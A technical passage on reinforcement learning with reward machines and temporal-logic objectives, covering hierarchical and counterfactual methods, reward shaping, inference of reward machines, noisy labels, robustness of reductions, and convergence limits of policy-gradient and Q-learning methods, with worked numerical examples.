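Here the mistake only makes the robot slower, but the same mechanism can make it fail. Suppose instead that the route by the near machine takes seven steps in total, and that the robot breaks a vase between that machine and the office in one run out of five. The route by the far machine takes eight steps and is safe. Their expected returns are 0.8 × 0.9⁶ = 0.43 and 0.9⁷ = 0.48, so the optimal policy takes the safe route. HRM still goes to the near machine, because the vase doesn't affect the option for getting coffee. Once the robot has coffee, the risky way to the office is worth 0.8 × 0.9³ = 0.58, while going back to join the safe route takes eleven steps and is worth 0.35. HRM therefore converges to a policy that fails in a fifth of its runs, although every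 optimal policy for the same reward succeeds.

A designer could prevent this by giving the reward machine a separate state for each source of coffee. The high-level policy could then choose between two options. The rewards would stay the same, so whether HRM finds an optimal policy can depend on how the designer structures the machine.

Splitting states helps less when it matters how the agent arrives at a point. In the lap-running task, HRM learned to reach each point at full speed, overshot, and completed about six laps. CRM learned to brake before the turn and completed about nine. On the chain of five points, where there is no reason to brake, HRM performed best, reaching the end in under 90 steps.

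Such a loss can look small or large depending on the measure. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps when 100 would be enough. Its reward per step is 96% of the optimum, but its discounted reward is 66% of the optimum at γ = 0.9 and 41% at γ = 0.8.

### Extra rewards for progress

Automated reward shaping leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the reward. It gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), its potential, and pays

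r′ = r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a run, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. If terminal states have potential 0, the total is −Φ(u₀) for every run. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies as well as which ones are optimal.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem in which the robot can trigger any event at will. For the coffee task at γ = 0.9, this gives −0.9 for u₀ and −1 for u₁. The robot then earns 0.09 for each step it wanders without coffee and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. Wandering forever is also worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so the two failures are still equal, as they were when both earned 0 before the potentials were added.

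An unfinished table can rank actions differently from a finished one. If all entries start at 0 and the step size is 0.5, one attempt raises the entry for stepping on a decoration to 0.45 and the entry for a harmless step to 0.045. For a while, the learned policy would step on the decoration rather than take the harmless step. Toro Icarte and colleagues started their entries at 2, which reverses the ranking, because one attempt lowers the decoration entry to 1.45 and the harmless entry only to about 1.95. The theorem holds for either starting value.

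Shaping sped up Q-learning and CRM in the gridworlds but made HRM worse. It lowered every method's performance in a continuous world of moving coloured balls, where the methods used neural networks.

### When the machine is unknown

So far the designer has supplied the reward machine. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm, JIRP, that infers the machine from the rewards. JIRP trains on its current guess at the machine, using a method identical to CRM when the values are in a table. If a run's rewards differ from those the guessed machine would give, JIRP stores the run as a counterexample. It then finds the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples and starts learning again.

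The true machine fits every counterexample, so the guess never has more states than the true machine. There are finitely many machines of that size for a given set of rewards, and each counterexample rules one out for good, so the guesses eventually stop changing. The last guess could still be wrong if every run is too short to reveal the error. Xu and colleagues therefore require episodes of at least

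2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. Under this condition, JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1. For ten environment states and four machine states, the formula gives 2¹¹ × 5 − 1 = 10,239 steps.

The exponential comes from a step in the proof that converts the environment into a deterministic automaton, which can need 2^|M| states. A simpler argument avoids it by running the environment, the guess and the true machine side by side. Their states form at most |M| · |A|² combinations, and the shortest run on which the guess and the true machine disagree never visits the same combination twice. That run therefore has at most |M| · |A|² steps, or 160 in the small example, and the rest of the proof doesn't need longer episodes. The table compares both bounds with the episode lengths in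 Xu and colleagues' experiments, assuming a reward machine with four states.

| Environment | States | Published bound | Simpler bound | Episode length used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small example | 10 | 10,239 | 160 | none |
| Office grid, 9 × 12 | 108 | about 3 × 10³³ | 1,728 | 1,000 |
| Minecraft-like grid, 21 × 21 | 441 | about 6 × 10¹³³ | 7,056 | 400 |

Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete, so the experiments also departed from the theorem by using a faster method that may return a larger one. Xu and colleagues say that the guarantee fails for this method. JIRP still reached optimal policies within 150,000 training steps in the office world and 400,000 in the Minecraft-like world. Two other methods had reached 60% and 50% of the optimal reward after longer training. The theorem can't explain this success. A more likely reason is that the tasks were short sequences such as "coffee,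 then office", for which a few dozen well-chosen steps are enough to show that a guessed machine is wrong.

### When the event labels are wrong

All these results assume that the labelling function is correct. If the reward depends on sensor readings, errors can change which policy is optimal. Suppose the robot starts in the office, the coffee machine is ten steps away, and the coffee sensor gives a false alarm in one step out of ten. At γ = 0.99, waiting in the office for a false alarm has an expected return of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for setting out for the coffee machine and turning back at the first alarm. The optimal policy therefore earns its reward without fetching coffee, and CRM would converge to it.

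Even an accurate sensor leaves a lot of doubt about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, consider an office in which 2 of 108 cells have coffee and the sensor is right 99% of the time. After an alarm, the probability that there really is coffee is only

(0.99 × 2)/(0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

The Prob-IRM method therefore gives the policy a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. It also learns the reward machine from the noisy readings and a reliable signal of whether each run succeeded.

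The evidence for Prob-IRM is experimental. Prob-IRM solved most of the test tasks about as well as a policy with a correct handwritten machine, while a method that treated the sensor readings as correct got much worse as the noise increased. With sensors at 80% confidence, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, somewhat worse at four and much worse at five, because runs without a sensor error become exponentially rarer as sequences get longer.

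In one test, with noise in all the relevant sensors, the learned machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, false alarms gradually raised the estimated probability that the robot had already delivered the coffee, which could end the run too early. That estimate rose more slowly with the learned machine. So the machine that describes the task exactly may not be the best one to train with.

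A wrong map causes a different problem. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) describes an office with two rows of five cells, where one false obstacle label makes the task impossible to express as a reward machine. After collecting coffee, the robot can reach the office through the cell with the false label or through a real obstacle. Both routes produce the same sequence of labels (coffee, nothing, obstacle, office), but the first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0. No reward machine can predict both rewards, so JIRP would never find one that does. Other errors are harmless, such as mistaking coffee for water when the task accepts either.

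Verginis and colleagues extend JIRP so that the robot updates its map with each observation. They prove that the extended algorithm converges to an optimal policy if, after finitely many episodes, the most probable label is correct in every cell. The proof also requires Xu and colleagues' condition on episode length, although the floor-plan experiments stopped episodes at 1,000 steps. When Verginis and colleagues turned off the map updates for comparison, they had to drop 12 of 75 floor plans because the search for a reward machine took too long.

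Repeated observations can meet the condition on labels if the sensor's errors are independent and the robot knows how often they occur. If a camera mistakes the same glass door for an obstacle every time, more observations will only make the robot more confident in the wrong label.

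## Nearly optimal policies can be far from correct

Even when the reward machine and labels are correct, the theorems so far cover only policies that earn the maximum reward. For example, with suitable rewards and a suitable discount factor, the main LTL theorem in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* covers the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, but not one that earns 99% of the maximum.

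Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its station forever. From the station it can walk another round, which always brings it back, or take the stairs, where it breaks. Training has produced a policy that takes the stairs with probability 1/10,000 at each visit. Under eventual discounting, which discounts once per accepting visit, this policy earns 99% of the maximum reward at γ = 0.99. Its satisfaction probability is 0, because a robot that takes this risk forever is certain to break eventually. If the risk is one in a million, the policy earns 99.99% of the maximum and its satisfaction probability is still 0.

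Other discounted rewards have the same problem here, even if the designer knows every transition probability. A discounted return depends almost entirely on the early part of a run, so a tiny risk per round barely changes it, but any risk above zero lowers the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0. Policy-gradient training tends to produce policies with such a risk, because it usually leaves every action with some probability. That hardly mattered for the courier, which chose between the stairs and the ramp only once, but the patrol robot chooses again at every visit.

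### Robust reductions

Alur and colleagues define the missing property for what they call sampling-based reductions. In such a reduction, a designer may change the environment as well as the reward, for instance by adding an automaton or a sink, as long as a program can simulate the new environment without knowing the old one's transition probabilities. The reduction includes a function f that converts each policy for the new task into a policy for the original task.

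A reduction preserves optimality if f converts every optimal policy for the new task into an optimal policy for the original one. It is robust, or near-optimality preserving, if for every environment and every ε > 0 there is some ε′ > 0 such that f converts every policy within ε′ of the best on the new task into a policy within ε of the best on the original task. ε′ may depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so it need not be computable in practice. Every robust reduction also preserves optimality, since an optimal policy is within every ε′ of the best.

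In the patrol example, a designer could ensure the robot never uses the stairs by choosing an f that always selects the most likely action. But Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of f, reward and added states gives a robust reduction from safety or reachability to discounted rewards in every environment.

The proof compares two nearly identical environments. Suppose a robot must stay safe forever and can either wait or leave. In building A, waiting is always safe and leaving always causes an accident. In building B, waiting causes an accident with probability δ at each step, and leaving takes the robot to a permanently safe place with probability δ. A robot that waits forever in B is certain to have an accident, so the optimal policy there is to leave at once, which succeeds with probability δ. In A, the same policy keeps the robot safe with probability 0, while waiting forever keeps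 it safe with probability 1.

This makes safety what Alur and colleagues call a non-robust specification. A specification is robust if any policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model of the environment is nearly optimal in the real one. Discounted rewards are robust because the early steps determine most of the return, and small errors in the transition probabilities have little effect on those steps.

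Suppose a robust reduction from safety to discounted rewards existed. It cannot use the transition probabilities, so it produces the same new states and rewards for both buildings, and the new transition probabilities differ by at most δ. For building A, let ε = ½ and let ε′ be the corresponding number from the definition. Since discounted rewards are robust, we can make δ so small that any optimal policy for B's new task has a reward within ε′ of the maximum in A's. Because such a policy is optimal for B's new task, f must convert it into the policy that leaves at once. But the same policy is nearly optimal for A's new task, so f must convert it into a policy with a satisfaction probability of at least ½ in A. This is a contradiction, since leaving at once has a satisfaction probability of 0 in A.

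The waiting room from the earlier impossibility proof gives a similar pair of buildings for reachability. In one, the exit opens with probability δ at each step, and in the other it never opens. If trying for the goal immediately sometimes fails, waiting is optimal in the first building but always fails in the second.

The theorem assumes that each step of the new task uses at most one step of the original environment, or more generally a bounded number. Alur and colleagues leave open whether allowing an unbounded number would help, and note that such a task might be very slow to simulate.

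### Ways around the theorem

The theorem does not apply to average rewards, because they are not robust specifications either. Under the reward machine in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and the two have the same maximum. A policy within ε of the highest average reward therefore has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best, so the machine preserves near-optimality with ε′ = ε. The patrol robot that sometimes takes the stairs gets an average reward of 0, because it eventually breaks in every run.

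The problem is then in the training rather than the reward. For thousands of rounds, the robot that will eventually break collects the same rewards as one that never will, so a program that estimates average reward from finite runs can easily overestimate the breaking robot's average.

Another approach does without a translated reward. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, run Q-learning with no discount factor and fix the table's entries at 1 for the goal and 0 for every other place where a run can end. The value of a policy is then its probability of reaching the goal, so a policy with a nearly optimal value also has a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. They prove that the table converges with probability 1 if the robot cannot put off the end of the run forever. In other environments, the designer must first merge each region where the robot could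 stay forever into a single state, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

A designer can also change the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of LTL in which "always safe" has the value 1 − λᵏ if the first violation comes at step k, with λ < 1. Small errors in the transition probabilities then do little harm. But at λ = 0.99, a policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident at each step scores 0.99, even though an accident is certain eventually. The reward now matches the specification because the specification gives a late accident almost the same value as no accident.

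### A bound for every policy

Voloshin and colleagues prove a result about eventual discounting that covers all policies, however badly trained. Multiplying a policy's expected return by 1 − γ gives a normalised value v between 0 and 1. Let P be the policy's satisfaction probability, and let O be the expected number of accepting visits in the runs that fail. Then

|v − P| ≤ log(1/γ) · O

where log is the natural logarithm. As before, a successful run contributes 1 to v and a run that fails after k accepting visits contributes 1 − γᵏ, which is at least 0 and at most k · log(1/γ). So v is never below P, and it exceeds P by at most log(1/γ) · O.

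We can use this to bound the loss from imperfect training. Let v* be the highest normalised value and P* the highest satisfaction probability that any policy achieves. Since no policy's normalised value is below its satisfaction probability, v* is at least P*. If a trained policy has a normalised value within ε of v*, then

P ≥ v − log(1/γ) · O ≥ v* − ε − log(1/γ) · O ≥ P* − ε − log(1/γ) · O

The trained policy's satisfaction probability is therefore within ε + log(1/γ) · O of the best, where O refers to the trained policy alone. With ε = 0, this bound is at most half of Voloshin and colleagues' bound for optimal policies, because their bound allows for errors in both directions.

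At γ = 0.99, log(1/γ) is about 0.01. For a policy with ε = 0.02 whose failing runs make three accepting visits on average, the loss is at most 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. If they make 100 visits on average, the bound is about 1.03, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1. Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers the bound for 100 visits to 0.03.

The bound can be loose. The courier that breaks down after one visit in a hundred has O = 100 and a satisfaction probability of 0. Its normalised value at γ = 0.99 is 0.50, so the true gap is about half what the lemma allows. But a gap of 0.50 is still large enough to mislead a designer.

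To use the bound, the designer needs to know ε and O. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, v* is 1, and the designer can estimate ε from the rewards in long test runs. O is harder to estimate, because the designer has to watch runs until they fail. The patrol robot takes the stairs at one visit in 10,000, so a test of 100 visits would show a failure only about 1% of the time.

An optimal policy can fail the task even when a bound on success holds for every policy. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns each run a margin that is positive only if the run satisfies the task, and designs the reward so that maximising it maximises the expected margin. For every policy, the expected margin divided by the largest possible margin is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the task. Suppose the largest possible margin is 1, and one policy achieves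 it in 80% of runs and narrowly fails in the rest, while another always succeeds with a margin of 0.5. The bound holds for both, but the first has the higher expected margin, about 0.8, so maximising the reward selects it over the policy that never fails. However, if the environment has no randomness and the task is achievable from every starting state, every optimal policy succeeds with certainty.

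### Policies that fail late

With infinitely many policies, O may have no upper limit. Voloshin and colleagues write that some failing policies are then impossible to tell apart from correct ones "until the heat death of the universe". This can happen even in a three-state environment, such as the patrol robot's, if policies can be random. The robot's O is 1 divided by the risk per visit, so it grows without limit as the risk shrinks.

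Their "good news" is that computers have finite precision and can represent only finitely many policies, so O has an upper limit in practice. This is true, but the limit can be enormous. If the smallest probability that a program can represent is one in a billion, O can be as high as a billion for the patrol robot. To bring log(1/γ) · O down to 0.01, γ would have to be within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1.

Restricting the final policy to one fixed action in each state helps more, because it leaves a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Palasamudram and colleagues point out for reachability that if such a policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best by less than this gap, the policy must be optimal. But the designer doesn't know how large the gap is, and it can be very small.

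A near-maximal reward does guarantee good behaviour for a limited time. A run that makes at most n accepting visits contributes at most 1 − γⁿ to the normalised value, so the share of such runs is at most (1 − v)/γⁿ. For v = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, at most 5.5% of runs make 100 accepting visits or fewer. This bound can be computed without knowing O. It stops being useful at about 390 visits, where it reaches 100%, and a policy that always fails after exactly 390 visits does have a normalised value of 0.98. With γ = 0.9999, the bound stops being useful at about 39,000 visits.

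Voloshin and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. They suspect that the problem is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment, and they argue that even when eventual discounting selects a wrong policy, that policy is hard to distinguish from a successful one. They also suggest asking only for good behaviour over a long but finite time. How reassuring this is depends on how often the task allows accepting visits. If a robot visits its station once a day, 390 visits take more than a year. But for a task such as "eventually always yellow", the automaton can make an accepting visit at every step, so a robot that takes ten steps a second makes 390 visits in 39 seconds.

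### The "deferred" experiment

Hahn and colleagues met this problem in an experiment with their sink reward, under which each accepting transition moves the run to a rewarded sink with probability 1 − ζ. They studied the effect of ζ on "deferred", one of their 21 small test models, which has 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads down a chain with accepting transitions throughout, ending in a region with none. Action b leads down a chain without accepting transitions to a region where they continue forever. Always choosing b therefore satisfies the objective with probability 1, and always choosing a satisfies it with probability 0.

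Since b succeeds with certainty, the theorem holds and b has the higher expected reward for every ζ. Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ and averaged five experiments. When ζ was low, Q-learning estimated the same value for a and b. Their program chooses at random among actions it treats as tied, so the resulting policy took each action half the time and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimated value of a kept falling and reached its true satisfaction probability of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

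The tie follows from the formula 1 − ζᵏ for the chance of reaching the sink. Suppose a's chain has k = 20 accepting transitions, which is plausible for a model of this size. At ζ = 0.5, a's expected reward is only about a millionth below b's, which is the maximum, so a policy that always fails is nearly optimal and the theorem is correct but of no practical help. A higher ζ separates the two actions, lowering a's expected reward to 0.88 at ζ = 0.9 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99, but at ζ = 0.9999 an 80-step episode reaches the sink less than 1% of the time.

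Hahn and colleagues correctly reply that the result does not contradict their theorem. They add that the theorem suggests a "meaningful path" to the best strategy, along which intermediate strategies will generally get better at satisfying the objective. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because it compares final policies at different values of ζ and does not follow the policy during training. The claim is true in principle in this model, since any increase in the probability of choosing b raises both the reward and the satisfaction probability. But at ζ = 0.5, going from always choosing a to always choosing b raises the reward by a millionth, which is too little to guide the training.

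The claim can fail when there is one more route. Suppose action c succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise breaks the robot before any accepting transition. Its expected reward is 0.60 for every ζ. At ζ = 0.9, if a learner discovers c first, then a, then b, its reward rises from 0.60 to 0.88 to 1, while its satisfaction probability goes from 0.60 to 0 to 1. The theorem still holds at this ζ because b has the highest reward, but it does not guarantee that reward ranks a and c correctly.

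A higher ζ solves the problem in this example. Hahn and colleagues' proof implies that switching to a policy with a higher reward can lower the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the new policy's expected number of accepting transitions before its run settles into a final region. For the switch from c to a, f is 20, so the loss is at most 0.2 at ζ = 0.99. In fact, the reward ranks c above a whenever ζ is above 0.955. For policies that choose one fixed action in each state, some ζ is therefore high enough that no increase in reward lowers the satisfaction probability, although it may have to be higher than the theorem requires.

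For random policies, no ζ below 1 is high enough. Suppose ζ = 0.99 and a robot follows a route with a satisfaction probability of 0.9 and no accepting transitions in its failing runs. If the robot switches to the patrol with a 1 in 10,000 risk per visit, its expected reward rises from 0.90 to 0.99, but its satisfaction probability falls from 0.9 to 0. At any higher ζ, a patrol with a small enough risk has the same effect.

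## Local optima and function approximation

Suppose a designer has found a reward with none of the faults described so far, so that a policy's expected reward equals its satisfaction probability. A policy within ε of the maximum reward is then also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. Training can still end far below the maximum, because gradient steps can stop at a local optimum and a neural network's value estimates can be wrong.

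### Two junctions that look the same

The courier robot now passes two junctions on its way to the office and turns left or right at each. If it turns right twice, it always arrives. If it turns left twice, it has to take the stairs and arrives with probability 0.6. If it turns once each way, it ends up in a locked yard. The specification is "F office", and the robot earns an undiscounted reward of 1 on arrival, so its expected reward equals the probability that it satisfies the specification.

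The robot chooses from its camera image, and the junctions look identical. The automaton doesn't help, because for "F office" it stays in the same state until the robot arrives. If the policy turns right with probability p at each junction, its expected reward is

J = p² + 0.6(1 − p)²

The slope of J is 3.2p − 1.2, which is negative below p = 0.375 and positive above it. Gradient ascent from p = 0.4 therefore approaches p = 1 and a satisfaction probability of 1, while from p = 0.3 it approaches p = 0 and a satisfaction probability of 0.6. The initial reward is slightly higher at p = 0.3 (0.384) than at p = 0.4 (0.376), so it does not indicate which starting point leads to the better policy.

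The robot can represent the optimal policy, which is "always right", but it can't change its behaviour at one junction without changing it at the other. At p = 0.3, turning right more often at the first junction helps only if the robot also turns right at the second, which it seldom does. Starting at p = 0.5 would avoid this problem, but a network with random initial weights, or one already trained on another task, may not start there.

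Now let the second choice depend on the first. The policy has three probabilities of turning right: p at the first junction, q at the second after a right turn, and r at the second after a left turn. The expected reward is

J = pq + 0.6(1 − p)(1 − r)

If all three probabilities start at 0.3, gradient ascent first lowers p to about 0.25, because turning left still gives a higher expected reward. Meanwhile q keeps rising, because after a right turn another right turn is always better. Once q is a little above 0.5, turning right first becomes better, and p and q both approach 1. They also approach 1 from any other starting point where no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

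*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that there are no such traps if the set of policies is closed under policy improvement and some further conditions hold. Every point where the gradient is zero is then optimal. A set is closed under policy improvement if, for each policy in it, the set also contains one that takes the best action in every situation, assuming that the old policy takes over afterwards. The set of policies without memory is not closed in this way. If the old policy is "always left", the new one must turn right at the second junction if the robot turned right at the first, and left everywhere else. A robot that can't tell the junctions apart can't do that.

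A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so changing its behavior in one situation can also change its behavior in another. Missing information has the same effect, because a policy must treat situations it cannot tell apart the same way. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2025), written around 2000 and posted online much later, presents a policy-gradient method for robots that observe only part of the environment's state. It proves that the method's gradient estimates converge, but aims only for a locally optimal policy.

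### What is proved for tables

Guarantees of a global optimum exist when the policy has a separate score θ(s, a) for each state and action. A softmax policy makes the probability π(a|s) of each action proportional to the exponential of its score. The gradient is then

∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the robot spends in state s. The advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of action a in state s minus the value of state s. The gradient can therefore be close to zero because no action has an advantage, which is what we want, but also because the robot rarely visits the state or rarely tries the action.

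Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent on such a policy nevertheless converges to the optimal value in every state. They assume that the program uses the exact gradient, that each state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training, and that the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8 for rewards between 0 and 1. This limit is about 10⁻⁷ at γ = 0.99 and about 10⁻¹⁶ at γ = 0.99999, a value used with some temporal-logic rewards.

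The theorem does not give a rate of convergence. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. The constant includes the factors 1/(1 − γ)⁶ and 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that training ever gives to an optimal action. With ten states, γ = 0.99, c = 0.1 and returns of up to 100, the bound guarantees a return within 1 of the optimum only after more than 10¹⁷ steps. This is an upper bound, so real runs may be much faster.

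But c can get very small. In an example by Mei and colleagues, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 is close to optimal after 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy needs more than 7,000 steps just to get away from the second-best action. At the start, that action's score rises more than four times as fast as the best action's, because the policy tries it five times as often. Once the second-best action dominates, the policy almost never tries the best one, whose advantage is only about 0.1. The reward stays near 0.9 for thousands of steps, and someone watching it could easily conclude that training had finished.

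### Convergence that takes too long

The same effect can be far worse when one choice depends on another. Suppose the robot with memory starts with a 1% probability of turning right in each of its three situations. Turning right first looks bad because a second right turn is unlikely, so p, the probability of turning right first, falls. As p falls, the robot less often reaches the situation where it could learn the second right turn. By the time q, the probability of that second turn, is high enough for p to start rising, p is about 10⁻²⁸.

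The table shows how many steps it takes until the robot turns right at the first junction half the time, with a step size of 1 and exact gradients.

| Training method | Steps until p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, every run starts at the first junction | more than 10²⁸ |
| Gradient ascent, runs start equally often in all three situations | about 1,600 |
| Natural policy gradient | 25 |

In ordinary 16-digit arithmetic, the robot in the top row would never get there, because the updates become too small to change the stored scores.

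The middle row shows why Agarwal and colleagues require some runs to start in each state. If a third of the runs start just after a right turn, the robot learns the second right turn no matter how small p is. A simulator may allow such starts, but a real robot usually has to start where it is. Mei and colleagues prove that if runs don't start in every state, gradient ascent can converge to a suboptimal policy. In their example, a set of separate one-state problems, runs never start in one of the problems, so the policy never improves there.

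Natural policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the action's advantage, without the factors for visits and probability. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps to come within ε of the optimum, however many states there are. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is at most 20,000 steps. The guarantee still assumes exact advantages. In the junction example, p falls to about 0.001 during training, so a robot that had to estimate the advantages from its own runs would get only about one useful run in a thousand at that point.

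Even favourable starting conditions don't rule out extreme slowness. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, start with all actions equally likely and runs that begin equally often in every state. For any γ above 0.96 and a large enough set of states S, they construct an environment in which ordinary gradient ascent with step size η needs at least

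(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The environment has at most three actions per state and a chain of key states. Each key state takes at least about as long to learn as the one two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. Leaving constants aside, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the next in this sequence takes 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

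The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) attributes this slowness to optimal actions whose probability gets close to zero, as in the junction example. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that gradient ascent finishes in a reasonable time. It doesn't predict how long training takes on an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues built their environment to be hard and gave it a huge number of states. That number must be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is 10¹² times the constant at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues suggest that the theorem also helps explain why practitioners prefer methods related to natural policy gradient, such as PPO.

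Another remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues prove that with this bonus the shortfall shrinks exponentially in the number of steps, though the rate again depends on the problem. But the policy now converges to the optimum of the altered reward, and that optimum gives every action some positive probability. The patrol robot is then certain to fail unless the designer removes the randomness after training.

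### Rewards at the end of a long chain

Temporal-logic rewards are often sparse. A robot may earn nothing until it completes a sequence of goals, and until then the gradient contains almost no information. Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, only one of which moves the robot forward, and a reward only at the far end. Suppose the policy gives the forward action a probability below 1/4 in every state. For long enough chains, the size of the gradient is then at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600 this is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the best.

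A program that stops when the gradient is small would stop immediately. Agarwal and colleagues prove that many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of J to escape flat regions don't help. If the program estimates the gradient from sampled runs, the estimate will almost always be exactly zero, because the robot almost never reaches the end.

The task itself isn't hard, since algorithms that keep a table and deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the chain. The result doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because all runs start at the same end of the chain.

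A neural network trained on sampled runs from one starting position therefore meets none of the main conditions: it has no separate score for each state and action, its gradients are estimates, and its runs don't start everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues do have a weaker result for policies with shared parameters. After enough steps of natural policy gradient, and up to constant factors, the remaining shortfall is at most

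√((κ · ε_stat + D · ε_approx) / (1 − γ)³)

Here ε_approx is the average squared error of the best fit the parameters allow, and ε_stat is the extra error from limited data. D and κ measure how well the training data cover the states that matter. Even with ε_stat = 0 and D = 1, an ε_approx of 10⁻⁴ gives a bound of 10 on a scale of 100 when γ = 0.99. The bound gets worse as γ approaches 1, and many temporal-logic rewards require γ to be close to 1.

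### Acting on slightly wrong values

When value estimates are slightly wrong, the learned policy may choose a worse action. Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* bounds the resulting loss in expected return.

Let V* be the optimal value function and suppose the estimate is within ε of it in every state. Let z be the state where the resulting policy loses the most, and call that loss L. In z, an optimal action is a, but the policy takes b because b looks at least as good. The estimated value of the next state can be up to ε too low after a and up to ε too high after b. Since the next state's value is discounted by γ, the true difference between the two actions is at most 2γε:

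Q*(z, a) − Q*(z, b) ≤ 2γε

After taking b, the policy continues from some other state, where it loses at most L. Discounting this further loss gives

L ≤ 2γε + γL, and so L ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)

For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99. If values are satisfaction probabilities, no policy can lose more than 1, so the second bound is vacuous. For Q-value estimates, which Q-learning produces, the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), which gives 0.2 and 2 for the same values of γ. At γ = 0.99999, every estimate would have to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

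Baxter and Bartlett point out that the loss reaches the bound in some decision processes. A small error can ruin the patrol robot's policy completely. Suppose that at each visit to the station the robot can walk the safe round or take a short cut on which it breaks one time in 50. If values are undiscounted satisfaction probabilities, the safe round has a Q-value of 1 and the short cut 0.98, since the robot could choose the safe round at every later visit. A network with errors of 0.01 can output 0.99 for both. If the tie goes to the short cut, the robot takes it at every visit and is certain to break eventually.

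A designer can't measure ε directly because V* is unknown. Singh and Yee note that ε is at most δ/(1 − γ), where δ is the largest amount by which one more exact update would change any estimate. The bound then becomes 2γδ/(1 − γ)², so guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99 requires a δ of at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶. δ is also a maximum over all states, while most training methods reduce an average error.

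Baxter and Bartlett observe, however, that a policy can be good without accurate values, as long as the estimates put the actions in the right order. A network whose values are all 0.3 too high can still produce an optimal policy, so a useless bound doesn't show that the policy is bad.

### Values that never settle

The loss bound assumes that training has produced good estimates. Q-learning eventually produces them when it stores each value separately in a table, but it may not converge when the estimates share weights.

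Suppose a corridor leads to a room where the run ends, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The program represents the value of the corridor as w and that of the room as 2w, with a single weight w. Setting w to 0 is exactly right. But an update in the corridor moves its value towards the discounted value of the room, and thereby raises the value of the room as well:

w ← w + α(2γw − w)

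With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, each such update multiplies w by 1.098, so 100 updates make w more than 10,000 times larger. An update in the room multiplies w by 0.6, which cancels about five corridor updates. So w shrinks if the program trains on both places equally often, but grows without limit if it trains on the corridor six times as often as on the room.

A robot that walks through the corridor into the room produces balanced data. But many programs reuse stored steps, or learn about one policy while following another, and then the proportions can be quite different. CRM's imagined steps, which let a robot without coffee learn about delivering it, also change the proportions. In a similar example from Baird in 1995, several outer states lead to a central one and share a weight with it. Every reward is 0 and the network can represent the correct values, but the weights still diverge.

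In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) prove that Q-learning converges for estimates that are linear in the weights if the data sufficiently cover the actions of every policy it might learn. They write that this condition "will seldom be met in practice". If the inputs to the estimate are equally large for all actions, the condition can hold only when the discount factor γ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. At that value, a reward 15 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value.

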